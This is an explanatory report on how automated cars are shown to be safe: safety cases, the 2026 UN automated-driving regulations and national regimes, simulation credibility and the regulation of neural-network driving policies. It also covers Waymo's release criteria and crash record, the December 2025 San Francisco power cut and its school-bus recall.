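The European Commission tested two possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers, according to an October 2026 summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Such a measure is useful for choosing recordings to review, but crashes are so rare that most of its alarms would still come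 from drives without one. Automated cars may also crash for different reasons than people do.

### The safety case

Developers cannot tell from any one of these results alone whether the car is safe enough, so they combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* how the robotaxi company Waymo does this. They describe the safety case for a driverless service as a formal explanation of how the company decides that the system is safe enough for public roads.

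For the pedestrian behind the van, the main claim might be that the car creates no unreasonable risk in such situations within its operational design domain. The developer then has to argue that the test cases represent the ways people step out, that the car meets the pass criterion in these cases, and that the simulator reproduces the car's braking and perception. If the real car needs two metres more to stop on the track than the simulated one, the 15,625 simulation results become much weaker evidence.

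UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. It lists hazards and questions that developers have to consider and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe particular road tests or set a maximum crash rate. A perfect score on CoRL2017 could be part of such a case, but the developer would have to explain what driving in Town 2 shows about the streets where the car will operate.

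A safety case can look complete and still miss a serious hazard. After a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A driving company could make a similar mistake by treating millions of uneventful miles as proof that its list of hazards is complete.

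### The UN rules and their status in late 2026

Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States had grown to about 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for self-driving vehicles, issuing the same requirements as two regulations. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that allows a vehicle approved in one participating country to be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals.

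Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN rules apply to systems at Level 3 or above, which perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain. They do not cover driver assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised). Systems covered by the rules must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

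Manufacturers have to support this with several kinds of evidence. Auditors examine the safety management system, the company's processes for finding and correcting hazards from development to the end of the vehicle's use. The manufacturer also tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and submits a safety case. After release, it has to monitor the vehicles and report on their performance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that each vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

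In March 2026, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach makes sense because developers could optimise their systems for a fixed list of, say, twenty scenarios, much as researchers did with CARLA's two towns. The same list would also hardly suit both a motorway lorry and a city taxi.

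The disadvantage is that two authorities may judge the same evidence differently, and the public gets no common score. The wording also needs work, since a UK paper from September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists requirements without a matching assessment and assessments without a matching requirement. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of a developing framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

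Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. UN News had expected it to enter into force in about a month, but under the official notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), participating countries have six months to object, until 30 January 2027. The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than one fifth of them object. That would take 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely because the June vote was unanimous among those who took part.

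The global technical regulation doesn't bind car makers directly. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each country is expected to begin incorporating some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it can't do so has to notify WP.29 and give the reason. (NHTSA is the US road safety agency.)

A document to help manufacturers and authorities apply both texts went to WP.29's November 2026 session, and a second phase of amendments is planned for 2026 to 2028.

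### Europe, Britain, America and China

National rules differ mainly in whether an authority examines the system before release.

| Place | Main rules in late 2026 | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Own approval rules since 2022; UN regulation to follow | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Permits for pilot services, later authorisation |
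| United States | General vehicle standards, crash reporting and voluntary guidance | No federal approval of driving ability; some states require permits |
| China | Mandatory national standard in preparation in June 2026 | Permits for trials |

The EU already requires much of the evidence that the UN regulation requires. Its 2022 rules, on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios throughout its life, and specify parameters for these scenarios. A 2026 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, adds specifications for automated valet parking. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026), UN regulations can enter EU law either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules. Publication in the EU's Official Journal completes the process.

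The UK's Automated Vehicles Act sets a standard similar to the UN's, requiring authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government announced that small commercial services without safety drivers could start under separate permits before the full scheme begins.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which contain no test of how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. States such as California decide whether a company may test or operate driverless cars on their roads. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. The proposed topics include safety cases, remote assistance and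 testing methods.

China plans more detailed requirements than the UN's for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that the Chinese standard had been drafted by June and was awaiting approval. It includes standardised test scenarios, so test results may be easier to compare than under the UN rules alone.

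Chinese researchers have developed a method for testing whether automated cars obey traffic rules. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the method covers 12 core driving tasks and has 398 evaluation criteria, which testers apply in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads.

### When does a simulation count as evidence?

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must show that their test environments are credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says that this applies to track and road tests as well as simulation. EU rules have similar criteria for the "virtual toolchain", which is all the models and software that produce a simulation result. The criteria cover what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it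 suits the system and domain under test. Even the UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex on the subject, according to its contents on EUR-Lex.

For the parked van scenario, a developer could run 20 cases on a track and repeat them in simulation. Both tests could give the same collision result for different reasons, so the developer should also compare the distance at first detection, the delay before braking and the stopping distance. If the simulated car stops half a metre short of the pedestrian but the simulator can be off by as much as one metre, the case shouldn't count as a pass.

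The required size of such a safety margin is still under discussion. A 2026 UN workshop on virtual testing, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, did not resolve questions about credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, or about the qualifications that authorities and test organisations need. An authority without simulation experts may have to accept the developer's own judgement of the simulator.

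A simulator also has to be credible for the particular driving system being tested. A modular planner that receives a list of objects may need only correct positions and speeds, but an end-to-end policy responds to pixels, so the texture of a wet road can affect its driving. A comparison that validates the simulator for the planner therefore doesn't validate it for the end-to-end policy.

### What do the rules require of neural networks?

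The UN rules apply to the whole automated driving system, whatever software it uses, and so far contain no separate tests for end-to-end policies. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether such requirements are needed. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that end-to-end systems can respond flexibly to traffic and need less detailed maps, but that it is hard to see why they make a decision, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Japan wants regulators to identify the issues and then discuss possible requirements before amending the text. The GlobalAutoRegs agenda for a December 2026 meeting in The Hague includes the topic.

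Another UN group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems for June 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its draft lists risks such as distribution shift, insufficient test coverage and conditions that change after release, with illustrative examples of what manufacturers can do about each. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* says that an international standard on road vehicles and AI describes properties developers can use to argue that a system is safe, but doesn't cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

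End-to-end policies are particularly hard to retest after an update. Engineers who change the braking module of a conventional system can focus their tests on braking, though they still need to check how the module interacts with the others. Retraining an end-to-end policy to stop sooner for pedestrians changes weights that also affect how it turns left. The old test results may no longer apply, so engineers have to rerun a large part of the test catalogue.

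The Netherlands has proposed an audited AI management system that would cover data, training, validation and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one intended advantage is that authorities would not need special AI tests or have to reapprove the model after every update, which would make it easier to release corrections quickly. But Codevilla and colleagues found that networks from the same training procedure could behave very differently in traffic when only the random seed changed, so an audit of the procedure can't replace tests of the network that will drive the car.

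### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo operates driverless robotaxis in several American cities. Its system is more complex than the simple policies in the CARLA papers, but it contains many learned networks, so Waymo faces most of the testing problems described here.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the industry has not agreed on how to decide when a system is ready. Waymo uses twelve criteria, which together are meant to establish that the system meets its requirements, performs well where it will operate, reduces known risks and has monitoring that can find new ones. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that no single metric or method is enough. Each criterion affects the decision to release, and its results become part of the safety case.

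Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the decision as an assessment of residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safety measures. The 2023 paper by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues divides its acceptance criteria for driving behaviour along five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it could mean for the parked van |
|---|---|
| Potential severity | Could the pedestrian die, or only suffer a bruise? |
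| Role in the conflict | Did the car create the danger, or respond to someone else's action? |
| Behavioural capability | Which driving skill is involved, such as anticipating or braking? |
| State of the system | Are all sensors working, or has one failed? |
| Level of aggregation | Does the criterion concern one event or the whole fleet? |

Assessing specific situations separately prevents a good average from hiding a serious weakness. For example, a fleet could have few crashes overall but respond badly to pedestrians whenever one camera is dirty. Outsiders can use the published framework to ask better questions, but they can't reproduce the deployment decision without the thresholds and the underlying results.

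### Waymo's safety record

Results after release are easier to check because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA and can't simply choose which ones to count. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

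The estimate for human drivers is less certain than Waymo's mileage, because people don't report every minor crash and don't drive exactly the same streets at the same times as Waymo's cars. Waymo's researchers also wrote the comparison. These problems can hardly explain differences as large as 85% and 92%. But 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fatality test with no deaths, so the study provides much weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries.

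A crash rate also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash. Two of them attracted public attention in late 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Several Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

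Waymo said it had prepared its cars to treat an intersection with unpowered traffic lights as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation of their assessment from a remote employee before proceeding. So many requests came at once that the answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

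A test with one car and one dark traffic light would probably not have revealed this, since each car could have passed on its own. If 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive every minute, 600 are waiting after half an hour, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. To find this delay, testers would have had to simulate the whole fleet, its communications and its staff during a power cut.

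In UN discussions in October 2026, the UK suggested that new requirements might cover how a driving system performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year.

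Waymo updated its software in November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The school district reported further violations after the update. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry. Waymo said none of the incidents had caused an injury.

School buses are a much more basic omission than a city-wide power cut, since they stop on American streets every school day and the rule on stopping for them is in every driver's handbook. Waymo may still have tested them, and the cars may have stopped in those tests but failed with other bus positions, road layouts or timing of the bus's lights. A failure rate can't be calculated from the 19 violations without knowing how many times the cars met a stopped bus and obeyed the rule.

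What counts as a failure matters as much as the choice of scenarios. Crash records don't show a fault when a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Similarly, a CARLA policy could run red lights on empty roads and still succeed in every NoCrash episode. To catch the school bus fault before release, testers would have to count passing the bus as a failure even when no child steps out.
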